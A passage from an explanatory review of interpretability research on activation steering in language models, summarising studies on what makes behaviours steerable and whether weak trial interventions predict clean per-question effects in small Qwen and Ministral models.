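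One explanation is that adding the same instruction to every prompt adds a similar difference to every pair. This makes the differences agree more, whether or not the model represents the behaviour coherently. High agreement therefore doesn't cause good steering, and a researcher can't make a behaviour easier to steer just by choosing prompts that raise agreement.

The vectors from different types of prompt pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, but behaviours that were easy to steer with one type of prompt were mostly easy with the others. This suggests that the difficulty of steering comes from how the model represents the behaviour, at least for a method that adds the same vector to every input.

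Braun also trained classifiers to find other directions, which separated the two groups without any overlap, even for behaviours that were hard to steer. That result means little, because Braun evaluated the classifiers on the same 1,000 activations used to train them. With 4,096 numbers per activation, a classifier can separate almost any 1,000 examples perfectly.

All of these results come from one fairly old model and multiple-choice questions. They are also correlations, so showing what causes steering to fail would require an experiment that changes how a model represents a behaviour.

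### Testing a weak intervention first

In *Predictive Memory Localization*, Jing, Tian and colleagues (2026) asked whether a researcher can predict if an intervention will work on an individual question. They steered Qwen3 1.7B, a small base model, at layers 7 and 11, using 3,000 questions from nine public datasets on science, mathematics, common sense and other subjects.

Each question had its own directions, built from statements of the right answer and of a wrong one. The target of the intervention was the margin between the two answers on three reworded versions of the question:

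$$m(x) = \log p(\text{right answer} \mid x) - \log p(\text{wrong answer} \mid x).$$

The researchers tried both to raise and to lower the margin. They also measured it on three questions about related facts and four tests of general ability. They used the effects of random directions to set a threshold for each kind of change, and called an intervention clean if it moved the target past its threshold without damaging the other answers.

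Even the best directions rarely worked. At layer 7, the strongest method had a clean effect in 12.3% of cases, compared with 8.9% for random directions. The gap was larger in Qwen3.5 2B, where the best result was 31.2%, compared with 7.2% for random directions. Steering one question at a time in these small models is therefore a hard test for any predictor.

The researchers then trained classifiers to predict the effects of interventions at strengths of 0.25 and 0.5. They started with basic information, such as the original margins, the method and the layer. Next they added static localization features, such as how well right and wrong statements separate in the activations without any intervention. Finally, they added the model's response to a weak trial intervention at a strength of 0.1.

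The table shows how well each set of information predicted eight outcomes, including target effects, damage and clean effects, on questions held out from training. Each figure is the average AUROC over the eight outcomes. AUROC is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen case with the outcome higher than one without it, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Model | Basic information | Plus static localization | Plus weak trial |
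|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.612 | 0.611 | 0.828 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.621 | 0.634 | 0.805 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 0.615 | 0.637 | 0.801 |

The weak trial improved prediction a lot, while static localization added almost nothing. In Qwen3 1.7B, prediction worked about as well on entirely held-out datasets or subjects.

Part of this success is expected. If the response grows in proportion to the strength, a trial at strength 0.1 that moves the margin by 0.05 implies a change of 0.25 at strength 0.5, which is above the threshold of 0.175 used for Qwen3 1.7B. This extrapolation predicted damage to related facts nearly as well as the full classifier (AUROC of 0.840 against 0.858). It was much worse at predicting clean effects (0.651 against 0.810), which depend on both the target and the possible damage.

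These findings don't necessarily conflict with the results on the 36 behaviours, where properties of the activations did predict steering, because the two studies made different comparisons. Braun and colleagues compared whole behaviours, averaging over hundreds of questions for each, while Jing and colleagues compared individual questions, each with its own directions. Hase and colleagues found a similar difference for facts, where the best layers on average were a better guide than the trace of any single fact. Properties of the activations may help a researcher decide which behaviours are worth steering, even if they can't predict which inputs will respond.

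Jing and colleagues also used the predictions to choose a strength for each case, or not to intervene at all. On 100 new questions, using one fixed strength damaged related facts in 6.0% of cases when lowering the margin and 5.2% when raising it. Using the predictions reduced these rates to 1.8% and 2.2%. This method took fewer than three measurements per case, compared with 26 for trying every strength. It did not intervene in 39% to 45% of cases.

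The practical gain was small. Clean effects were so rare that, even when a classifier had a high AUROC, on average only about a third of the cases it flagged as clean were clean. Choosing the strength was slightly better than doing nothing for lowering the margin, but not significantly better for raising it. In free writing, the interventions sometimes changed the text but did not reliably correct wrong answers.

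A weak trial is also informative mainly about the kind of intervention it tests. In a small additional experiment, Jing and colleagues checked whether a model's response to steering also predicted how well ROME edits to its weights worked. The connection was weak and varied with the outcome they measured.
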